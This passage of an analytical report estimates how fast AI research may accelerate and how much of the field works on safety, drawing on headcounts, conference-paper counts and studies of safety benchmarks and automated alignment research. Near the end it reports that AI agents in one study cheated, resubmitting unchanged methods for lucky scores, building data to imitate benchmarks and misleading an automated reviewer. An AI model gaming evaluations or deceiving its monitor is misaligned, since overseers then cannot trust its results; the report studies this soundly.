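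Surveys of this kind may also produce exaggerated estimates. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. It criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and said its own research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. METR also thought the report had neglected the possibility that AI research speeds up a lot before anyone fully automates it, so weak evidence of acceleration is not evidence that there is none.

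Epoch AI examined the work of 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public. It used language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which someone contributed contained more than 24 hours of work by this measure, up from 2% a year earlier. No one could have done that much unaided in a day, so AI is clearly adding to what engineers produce. But Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something simpler.

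Agents also seem better at some parts of research than others. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun a published study from its code and data, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally do better on well-defined optimisation problems than people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but often fail at complex debugging.

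This unevenness limits the overall gain. If two parts of a training process each use half the compute, and agents cut one half to almost nothing, total efficiency only doubles. After that, progress depends on the part that agents can't improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a similar limit for research tasks. Cheaper agents increase the amount of AI work, but more capable agents also shrink the set of tasks that only people can do. If people have to do a tenth of the work, even unlimited agents can make research at most ten times as fast. Reducing that tenth to a twentieth would double the limit.

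### Whether AI research can accelerate itself

If better methods produce better agents, and those agents find still better methods, progress could keep speeding up without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In Whitfill and Wu's model, where agents fully replace researchers, the condition for this acceleration depends on σ. If labour and compute are substitutes, λ has to exceed β, so that r is above 1. Estimates of r for software range from about 0.4 to 4, so they don't settle whether this condition is met. If labour and compute are complements, β has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because progress would then have accelerated even with a fixed number of human researchers.

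Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know σ by asking how much a slightly better model raises research effort now. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On past data, a 2.7-fold increase in effective compute adds about 6.5 points. If r is 1, researchers need 2.7 times as much effort to find the next 2.7-fold improvement in the same time. The 6.5-point gain has to supply that increase, which is about 15% more research effort per point.

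They estimated the actual figure from Anthropic's staff survey. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. If productivity has quadrupled since then, each point multiplied it by 4^(1/16), an increase of about 9%, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. A doubling would give only about 4% per point. The effect on research as a whole should be smaller still, since people are only one of its inputs.

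The threshold is just as uncertain, because it is based on methods improving threefold a year. If the 2026 estimate of tenfold is right and research effort still triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, so the fourfold uplift would exceed it. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year while methods improve at the old rate, r is lower and the threshold is higher. The average over 16 points also hides any recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit of each additional point is rising.

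Companies already have data that could settle much of this, including how fast their training methods improve and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents. Outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*.

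## How much research effort goes to safety

Outsiders have to estimate how much of the research effort goes to safety, and their figures range from about 0.1% of the field to more than 8%. The low figures come from counting people who specialise in safety, and the high ones from counting papers at leading conferences.

### Counting specialists

The most detailed public headcount dates from September 2025. Its compiler used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations that work on the safety of very advanced AI. He then made an intuitive guess at how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each had working on safety, after looking at its staff page, LinkedIn presence and recent output. The list has about 70 technical organisations, which study AI systems themselves, and more than 40 that work on policy, governance or advocacy. He put the technical organisations at 620 active FTEs,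 or 604 in a second version of the list, and the non-technical ones at about 500. In 2022 he had counted about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has 50 technical FTEs on the list. Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. About a fifth of the technical total falls under interpretability, but the categories are crude because each organisation has only one. Everyone counted at Anthropic, for example, is listed as an interpretability researcher. The non-technical total covers a wider mix of work, and only part of it is research. It includes 50 FTEs at the European AI Office, a regulator, and 20 at PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development.

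Growth from 300 to about 600 technical FTEs in three years is 26% a year. The compiler also fitted a curve to the years 2010 to 2025 and got 21% a year, or a doubling time of 3.6 years. That rate is probably too low, because his model assumes that every organisation has had its present staff since the year it started. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. The model's estimate for the whole field in 2015 is about 50 people, while someone who was around at the time guessed 30 at most. Growth from 30 to 600 in ten years would be 35% a year.

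But some of the apparent recent growth comes from better searching. The organisations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 have about 400 FTEs in total, a third more than the earlier count found. If they had that many in 2022, growth since then has been only about 15% a year. The data only narrow the growth rate to roughly 15% to 35% a year.

People in the field raised several objections to the headcount. The most important came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety group in Berkeley, who pointed out that it covers only organisations known for safety work. It may therefore miss a professor who works full-time on safety in an ordinary computer science department. The compiler agreed and added that the count also leaves out people who divide their time, such as someone who tests language models in general and sometimes works on alignment. He said he might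 add an "other" category for them.

The same researcher pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that call themselves safety groups. The technical list includes one group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs, and hardly anything else from China, which publishes more AI papers than any other country. The compiler replied that he might have missed some organisations and asked for suggestions.

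Even the organisations on the list may have more safety staff than it shows. The list gives the Berkeley group 10 FTEs, but one of the group's researchers estimated about 18. Another commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. The compiler said he had inferred the companies' numbers from their research agendas and publications, and had counted only teams that work on safety full time. He accepted that this could miss a lot of people at fast-growing companies.

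Some policy institutes are overcounted. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, said that perhaps a quarter of the 25 FTEs listed for the centre worked on the risks of very advanced AI, since it also studies ethics and the humanities. The compiler offered to lower the figure.

One reader also noticed that the figures for past years were higher in the new list, and suggested that the current total might need to rise by 50% to 100%, to roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. The compiler attributed the revisions partly to his new assumption about past staffing, which affects only the figures for past years. But the academics and Chinese groups missing from the list are enough on their own to make a total of 900 or more plausible.

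The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated in January 2023 that about 400 people worked directly on reducing the chance of an AI catastrophe, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. According to *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, about three-quarters of them did technical research, and perhaps another 800 people worked in complementary roles.

The closest figure to a count for 2026 also comes from 80,000 Hours. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) says "only a few thousand" people are focused on the most important challenges from AI. That figure includes work other than research and challenges other than misalignment, such as dangerous groups using AI to seize power, so it doesn't show that the field has tripled since the 2025 headcount. A reply under a post in Benjamin Todd's newsletter puts the number for misalignment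 alone at "thousands rather than tens of thousands", based on knowledge of the organisations involved.

### Counting papers

Counting papers can capture researchers whom any list of organisations would miss. A 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers accepted at the main ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences from 2019 onwards, except NeurIPS 2026, which has not yet taken place. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each paper's title and abstract and classified it as AI safety (frontier systems and misalignment), truthfulness and reliability (including explainability), ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

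| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 25-fold rise since 2019 starts from only nine papers, so counting a few more or fewer papers for that year would change it a lot. The rise since 2023 is more reliable and still more than fivefold in three years. Leaving out NeurIPS probably matters little, because the three conferences have had similar safety shares.

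False positives probably can't explain the rise either. The classifier flagged nine papers from 2019, so even if all nine were mistakes, its false positive rate that year was only about one paper in 300. The same rate in 2026 would produce fewer than 40 of the 999 safety papers. Recent papers may be harder to classify, though, because many more of them discuss harmful behaviour by language models without being mainly about safety. Authors may also have learned to describe ordinary work in safety terms, and a classifier that reads only the abstract would miss the difference.

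The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics. Interpretability was the largest, with 657 of the 2,328 papers across all years, followed by alignment training with 457. Both are among the topics where people disagree most about whether the work is safety research. Without them, safety's share of all the papers since 2019 would fall from 4.2% to 2.2%.

Some topics that safety specialists consider central hardly appear among the accepted papers. Only nine papers were about control, meaning methods for limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its developers. Five were about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the result. Much safety research never reaches a main conference, so accepted papers are a poor guide to how much people work on these topics.

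The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, has published much broader counts. *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. A later update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, again about 2%. Both counts cover articles with an English title or abstract.

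Safety research may have grown faster than the rest of the field even though its share was "still about 2%", because both figures are averages over six years and can hide changes within those years. ETO also reports that safety research grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022. If AI research as a whole grew by 9% a year, as in Stanford HAI's count, it grew by only about 54% over the same five years. Safety's share would then have risen about 2.7-fold within a period when it averaged 2%.

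Much of the gap between ETO's 2% and the 8.3% for 2026 is also due to the different years they cover. From 2019 to 2023, the safety share at the three conferences was about 0.9%. ETO's much wider definition of safety would explain its higher figure for roughly the same years.

The share also varies by country. Semafor, citing ETO's data, reported that 5% of the 172,621 AI papers American authors published between 2017 and 2021 were about safety, two and a half times the world share. In ETO's data for 2019 to 2024, 21% of safety articles had an American author and 12% had a Chinese one. China's share of all AI publications is much higher, at 29% in Yicai's figures, though ETO's data omits articles published only in Chinese. Chinese safety articles increased by 365% from 2019 to 2024 and American ones by 66%, so a share based mainly on American work would quickly become outdated.

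Measuring safety's share by number of papers also gives every paper equal weight. Safety articles in ETO's data averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for all AI articles. Weighting by citations raises safety's share from 2% to about 3.5%. The weighted share is a better measure of attention than of effort, since a widely cited paper doesn't necessarily take longer to write.

### What counts as safety

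ETO would probably count a paper on a new method for explaining a medical image classifier's decisions as safety research, because its definition includes explainability. The classifier used to sort the conference papers would more likely put it under truthfulness and reliability. Someone interested only in catastrophic risks would leave it out of both the safety total and any list of related work.

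ETO defines safety research as work focused on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal harmful side effects in real-world use. This includes work on alignment, undesired bias, monitoring, testing and robustness to unusual or hostile inputs. The definition excludes general improvements in accuracy, most privacy research, and research on indirect effects on society, such as how widespread AI might destabilise governments. CSET staff labelled articles by hand using this definition, and the project then combined keyword-based rules, each at least 74% precise, to train a classifier. ETO says the definition is broad by design and describes its totals as estimates.

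Counting ethics and fairness work as safety research can roughly double safety's share. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed irrelevant matches. The remaining 6,442 papers fell into three groups: those with only safety keywords, those with only ethics keywords, and those with both.

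| Papers included | Number | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety keywords only | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| The above, plus papers with both kinds of keyword | 3,483 | 3.4% |
| The above, plus papers with ethics keywords only | 6,442 | 6.3% |

The narrowest figure is fairly close to the 3.2% that the other conference count gives for 2020 to 2025, even though the two counts used different conferences and methods. The widest figure is somewhat inflated because three of the twelve conferences specialise in ethics, fairness or trustworthy machine learning. Those three contributed 1,603 papers. Even if all of them were relevant, removing them would still leave 4.8%.

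Including ethics papers in the safety count mostly adds different people as well as different topics. Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, 83% of co-author links joined people from the same group. So it matters whether a funder who asks for "the safety share" means the harm a biased hiring system does now, the risk of losing control of a future system, or both.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected almost equal numbers of ethics and safety papers, but these numbers don't show each topic's share of the field, because a longer list of safety organisations would have produced more safety papers. The collection is more useful for showing what a broad definition of safety includes.

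One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and assigned up to three risks to each paper. The safety papers most often dealt with faults in how people specify or build a system, such as poor modelling choices, overfitting to a particular dataset and unreliable benchmarks. Much of this is ordinary quality control that a company would want even if it had no interest in preventing serious harm.

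The ethics papers covered some of the same problems as the safety papers, including explainability, weak governance, misuse and changes in the data a system encounters. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the wording of the two groups' abstracts had become more similar over time, with the safety papers moving towards the ethics ones. They suggest that AI writing tools may explain some of this. If the topics themselves are converging, sorting papers by keyword will become less reliable.

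### Choosing what to divide by

The lowest share is 0.12%, which comes from dividing the 620 technical FTEs by the 519,000 AI developers in the United States. The 8.3% share of conference papers is about 70 times higher. The 0.12% figure is a poor measure because it compares safety researchers worldwide with developers in one country. A worldwide count of developers would make the share even smaller. But most developers, such as data engineers at insurance companies, aren't researchers, so they aren't a good comparison group for people who study problems like deception in language models.

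A fairer comparison would count researchers worldwide on both sides, in FTEs. Between 360,000 and 540,000 people publish AI research in a year. Many are students who also take courses, academics who teach, or scientists who mostly work on something else. If they spend an average of half their working time on AI research, they make up 180,000 to 270,000 FTEs, and the 620 safety FTEs are 0.23% to 0.34% of the total. Doubling the safety figure to allow for missing academics and Chinese groups raises the upper end to 0.7%. The average of half is a guess, but even if it were a quarter, the share would stay below 1.4% with the doubled safety figure.

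This is still far below 8.3%, mainly because most people who write safety papers don't work at the organisations on the list. At 4.2 authors each, the 999 safety papers of 2026 would have about 4,200 author places. If 620 people filled them all, each would need to appear on almost seven papers at just two conferences. Many researchers contribute to safety occasionally without specialising in it. In the collection behind *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, 9,634 people had written safety papers but nothing on ethics, and only 13% of them had more than one paper there.

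Leading conferences are also unrepresentative of AI research as a whole. They have moved heavily towards language models, where much of the new safety work is done. Papers on tumour detection in a radiology journal, for example, count towards the worldwide total of AI papers but not the conference total. So 8.3% is good evidence of safety's share of the most prestigious academic machine learning research, but its share of all AI research is probably lower.

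It is also reasonable to compare safety specialists with the people who build the most capable models, because those people's work creates many of the risks that safety specialists study. Frontier companies probably employ 4,000 to 15,000 researchers worldwide. That means there is one technical safety FTE for every 6 to 24 frontier researchers, or 4% to 13% of the two groups combined. A few safety researchers are counted in both groups, but the range is wide enough that this hardly affects it.

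| What is in the numerator | What it is divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| 620 technical FTEs, world, 2025 | AI developers, United States, 2026 | 0.12% |
| 620 to 1,240 technical FTEs, world | AI researchers in FTEs, world | 0.2%–0.7% |
| Safety articles, broad definition, 2018–2023 | AI articles with English titles and abstracts | about 2% |
| 620 technical FTEs, world, 2025 | The same people plus frontier researchers | 4%–13% |
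| Safety papers, narrower definition, 2026 | Papers accepted at ICLR and ICML | 8.3% |

Whether safety research is catching up or falling behind can depend on which group its staff are compared with. If technical safety staff grow by 21% a year and the number of people who publish AI research grows by 10%, safety's share of the research community rises by a tenth each year. But frontier companies' staff have grown two- to threefold a year. If the number of safety specialists doubled over three years while frontier staff doubled every year, the ratio of specialists to frontier staff would fall to a quarter of what it was.

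In 2023, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner contrasted about 300 alignment researchers with about 100,000 people working on AI capabilities, a comparison that became popular. The figure of 300 fits the evidence from the time, matching both the 2022 headcount of technical staff and three-quarters of the 400 people in the 80,000 Hours estimate. Based on the later list, the number might have been closer to 400, which is still a small fraction of 100,000.

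The figure of 100,000 is harder to defend as a count of any particular group. The method that gives 360,000 to 540,000 people publishing AI research in about 2024 would give roughly 330,000 to 500,000 for the year before. Frontier companies had far fewer than 100,000 researchers. The figure may be about right for people who regularly wrote papers for leading conferences, but many of them weren't doing work that would improve a frontier model. A count of only the researchers who advance the state of the art would be much smaller.

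The ratio of roughly one safety specialist to 300 AI researchers was the right order of magnitude for 2023, if "AI researcher" is defined broadly. It was a much less accurate measure of research effort. It compared 300 people working full time on safety with 100,000 researchers who presumably included students and others doing research part time, and it left out safety work by people outside the specialist organisations. Safety papers made up 1.5% of papers at the three big conferences that year, about five times the share the ratio implies. The number of specialists has since roughly doubled and the share of papers has risen more than fivefold, so the ratio is out of date for 2026.

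### Safety's share inside the companies

The share inside frontier companies may matter most, because their employees can work on unreleased models and change how the company trains them. The 2025 headcount lists 85 technical safety FTEs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. If each company had between 750 and 1,400 researchers, the range estimated for Anthropic in 2026, those 85 would be 2% to 4% of their researchers. Doubling the 85 to allow for the suspected undercount gives 4% to 8%. The companies were smaller in 2025, which would raise the share further. A single-digit percentage is plausible, but these figures are too rough for a more precise estimate.

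For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, all published by the end of 2025. Finke used a language model to classify each one by its title as safety, capabilities or something else. The share classified as safety fell clearly over time at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and perhaps rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

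The decline in Anthropic's safety share may have little to do with its research. A commenter noticed that some of its safety work appears only on a separate alignment blog, which the analysis left out, and Finke said he would need to add it. Finke also suggested that Anthropic's product teams might have become more vocal. The companies are also hard to compare because a front-page blog post and an entry in Google DeepMind's index of papers represent very different amounts of work. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its language models, which lowers its safety share.

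Secrecy is a more serious problem. Companies rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models, but many are willing to publish safety work. Suppose a company runs 100 projects, ten of them on safety, and publishes eight of the safety projects and nine of the other 90. Safety makes up 10% of its research but 47% of its publications. If the company then became more secretive about capabilities, safety's share of its publications would rise without anyone doing more safety research.

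Compute would be a more revealing measure than publications, but Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's compute, for instance, separates research from serving customers and does not separate safety from other research. A company could also classify some training runs, such as those that use human feedback, as either safety or other research, so an official figure for "safety compute" would mean little without a list of what it included.

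If each of the roughly 1,100 technical and non-technical FTEs in the 2025 headcount cost $300,000 a year, including overheads, safety work would cost about $330 million a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 30 times as much in three months. Part of that paid for serving customers, and part presumably paid for safety experiments, whose cost the $330 million largely excludes. Even if safety work actually cost three times as much, its annual total would be about a tenth of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in that quarter.

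## How the size of the field affects safety research and attempts to slow down

A larger AI research community trains more people who could work on safety and gives them better tools. It also offers those people other jobs, competes with them for chips, and may build dangerous systems before anyone knows how to control them. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

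### Where safety papers now come from

Most safety papers at the leading machine learning conferences now come from people with no visible tie to a specialist safety organisation. The 2026 conference count searched the affiliations and acknowledgments of safety papers for a list of such organisations, training programmes and funders. It found ties in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, and in 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. It estimates that the search missed about a tenth of the ties, which would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%.

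Some of the outsiders may still be full-time safety researchers, such as a professor who funds the work with an ordinary government grant. Specialist funders probably don't pay for most safety research. Open Philanthropy, by far the most often credited charitable funder, appears in the acknowledgments of only 120 of about 2,300 safety papers from all years.

The increase in safety papers came mostly from a change in what people chose to study, and only partly from growth of the whole field. If safety's share of accepted papers at the three conferences had stayed at its 2023 level, there would have been about 187 safety papers in 2025 instead of 744. The larger field mattered mainly because it had more people who could change topic.

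The wider AI field also supplied safety researchers with tools. They test their ideas on open-weight models, public code and training methods that other people mostly developed to make AI more useful. Safety research would move much more slowly if safety researchers had to build all of this themselves.

### Competition for people and chips

A graduate who could study deception in language models could often earn more by making the models better at programming. There is little direct evidence on how many people safety research loses this way. Suppose that growth brings 1,000 new researchers into AI, 50 into safety and the rest into capability research, while better pay draws 20 existing safety researchers into capability research. Safety research then gains 30 people and capability research gains 970, so safety receives 3% of the net growth rather than 5%.

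Chips are easier to analyse, because a chip that is training a more capable model can't run a safety experiment at the same time. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that divide their compute between customers, capability research and safety research. In the main scenario, 50% goes to capability research and 5% to safety. These shares are assumptions. So is the rule that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute, while the other half grows with the square root of safety's share:

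speed of safety learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / 5%)

Quadrupling the share to 20% makes safety learning only 1.5 times as fast.

Time makes a bigger difference in this model. A year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. A fast-growing field could therefore add safety researchers every year and still know less about how to control dangerous capabilities when it reaches them, because it gets there sooner.

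That conclusion also assumes that safety researchers learn the same amount in a year no matter which models are available. If the most important problems appear only in very capable models, researchers learn less in the years before those models exist, so losing some of those years matters less.

### Safety research that speeds up capability

Safety research that also advances capabilities, as training on human feedback did, can still be worthwhile if it removes more danger than it adds by bringing dangerous capabilities sooner.

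In Gan's model, when companies race at full speed, finishing one month sooner adds about 0.083 to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. Safety research that brought capabilities forward by a month would therefore have to remove more than 6% of the total hazard to be worthwhile. This is a rough estimate that depends on the model's scenario, which starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe.

The size of the field probably makes spillovers from safety research to capabilities less harmful. Thousands of frontier researchers are already looking for ways to improve models, and they would soon have found most of the improvements that a safety team discovers by accident. Such a discovery might bring an improvement forward by weeks, whereas in a tiny field it might have been years. Far fewer people would have found the team's safety result.

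### Safety scores that rise with capability

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and credit safety work with an improvement that came from making models more capable. Ren and colleagues tested how easily this could happen by comparing the safety results of 26 chat models with each model's combined capability score. This score captured 70.8% of the variation between the models on capability benchmarks.

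Ren and colleagues scored every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. A correlation of 100% means that the models rank in the same order on the benchmark and the capability score, and −100% means that the order is reversed. They treated any correlation below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising very capable AI | 88.8% |
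| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Understanding sentences chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
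| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

With only 26 models, a correlation between about −39% and +39% could plausibly be due to chance. The results for discrimination and human-written jailbreaks are therefore compatible with no relationship.

The clearest example is calibration, or whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. A model that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, even though both are perfectly calibrated. For language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure that isolates calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

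Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measure general capability. A company could therefore report progress on truthfulness and ethics just by training a bigger model. The researchers recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability.

One reply is that these correlations compare different models, whereas a safety researcher usually changes one model and measures the difference. A new training method could make a particular model more truthful without making it more capable, even if capable models are generally more truthful. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can hold the model constant, but say that norms for doing so have been weak. In image recognition, for example, early work on robustness used measures that controlled for capability, and later work moved away from them. This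 is a good reason to distrust scores in a company's announcement, but a much weaker objection to an experiment that holds the model constant.

Defenders of alignment research also distinguish between what a system can do and whether people can direct it. A model's abilities might carry over to a new situation while its good behaviour does not. Ren and colleagues answer that current alignment benchmarks don't capture this difference. If so, that is a stronger criticism of the benchmarks than of the research.

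### Developing protection first

If safety and capability advance together but not at exactly the same pace, funders might be able to change which comes first. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) propose using technologies that reduce the risks of other technologies, or that replace them with something less dangerous, and influencing when each arrives. Their model is low-emission energy, because governments gave it preferential support to reduce the harm from fossil fuels. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom, though the idea is older.

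In AI, this might mean paying for better defences against automated hacking before models become good at it. Sandbrink and colleagues suggest that the principle could inform government research budgets, regulation and philanthropy. They also find that it may still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology, which matters here because so many people already use AI.

The main objection is that nobody can separate the protective technology from the dangerous one. Work on one can spill over into the other, and a defence may depend on the technology it defends against. For example, a team can't fully test a defence against automated hacking without a model that can hack. Slowing the dangerous technology may therefore help before it arrives but do harm afterwards, because it also delays the defence.

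This objection holds for some research but not in general. In the 2024 data, resistance to jailbreaks didn't rise with capability, so improving it required separate work. Funders can choose projects of that kind without sorting the whole field into safe and dangerous research.

### What one more safety researcher adds

The usual case for joining a small field is that nobody has taken the best problems yet. The parallelisation exponent, λ, makes the argument more precise. If a field's output is proportional to R^λ, where R is the number of researchers, one more researcher adds about

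λ × R^(λ−1)

Suppose that safety research has 1,000 full-time researchers, AI research as a whole has 250,000, and λ is 0.5 in both. One more safety researcher then adds about 16 times as much output as one more researcher in AI as a whole, because √250 ≈ 16. If λ is 1, researchers don't duplicate each other's work, and the two add the same amount. As a percentage of their field's existing output, however, the safety researcher adds 250 times as much for any value of λ.

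The calculation assumes that newcomers can do useful work immediately, but someone has to show them which questions are open and which experiments have already failed. If a field has 200 people able to supervise and each can take three newcomers, the 601st has to learn alone. Mentoring evidently produces research. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, led 48 of the safety papers in the conference count, more than any other organisation on the list, although the count assigned credit generously. Google DeepMind's staff appeared on 107 papers but led only 42, so company researchers already put considerable time into projects that other people lead.

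Access to models is a harder limit, because an outsider can't examine an unreleased model or change how a company trains the next one. If a problem exists only in unreleased models, one more researcher inside the company may accomplish as much as several outside it. The effect of adding a safety researcher also depends on what that person would otherwise have done. Someone who leaves a capability team to work on safety also reduces the number of people doing capability research, unlike someone who would otherwise have studied astronomy.

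It is harder to say whether the field has enough good problems, because researchers disagree about which problems are good. There are plenty of measurable faults to work on, and recent evidence suggests that AI agents can now do much of that work.

### Automated safety research

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, whose model Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents.

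Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It could see the other agents' results before trying again.

The method's score on each of three to five benchmarks was the fraction it closed of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score √(0.4 × 0.1) = 20%, and a method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark would score zero. A separate check rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or instruction-following. This design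 largely avoids the problem that Ren and colleagues found, because it compares a model with an earlier version of itself.

For all ten faults, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience, for ideas on seven of the faults, and gave each person up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the faults, no human idea both improved the score and passed the capability check.

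Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair to the people, who couldn't test an idea and revise it. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which presumably did well by luck. But the difference in cost is large. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost roughly $130, not counting the chips. A person at the study's rate of $150 an hour costs $1,200 for eight hours.

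Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results either. Safety research may no longer lack ideas for dealing with faults that people can already measure well. Someone still has to notice that a fault exists and build a reliable test for it, and an additional researcher may now be most useful doing that.

A monitor caught 39 cases of cheating by the agents among 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In other cases, agents built training data to imitate the benchmark or misled the automated reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these cases, but the monitor, like the agents, was Claude, and it might have missed more determined cheating.

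In a final experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the ten faults Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, and the early version had already received some safety training.

Most of these experiments needed one chip and a model that anyone can download, so a small group outside the large companies could run similar ones. But capability researchers can use the same kind of agents, and they usually get clearer feedback. Chen and colleagues warn that harder faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Safety could then improve more slowly than capability even if both fields automated their work equally.

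### Why restraint is harder with more actors

An agreement to slow down can fail because a single participant goes ahead. If each of n independent actors has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is

P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each actor independently has a 5% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 23% with five actors and 92% with 50. To keep that chance at 5% with 50 actors, each could have only about a 0.1% chance of going ahead.

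The formula assumes that every actor is equally likely to go ahead, that they decide independently, and that one is enough to defeat the agreement. Independence is the most doubtful assumption. If all the actors study the same evidence and always reach the same decision, the risk stays at 5% however many there are. One company's decision to go ahead can also raise the risk by giving its rivals a reason to follow.

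The relevant number is how many organisations could do the dangerous thing, which is tiny compared with the number of AI researchers. The 72 AGI projects in the 2020 survey were spread over 37 countries, and people who dismissed safety concerns ran several of them, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Few of these projects could afford a frontier training run today. The cost of compute therefore keeps the number of capable organisations low even as the research community grows. Open-weight models raise it, since many more groups can modify a model than can train one.

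Even actors with good intentions have this problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which everyone wants to act only if the action would benefit the world. Each member estimates the benefit with some random error. Any member can act alone, so the one with the highest estimate decides what happens, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

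Suppose the action's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is about 50%, and with 20 it is 97%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share their reasons, take a majority vote, or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of their model, a person should act only if she estimates the benefit at more than 0.54 when there are two people, or more than about 1 when there are four.

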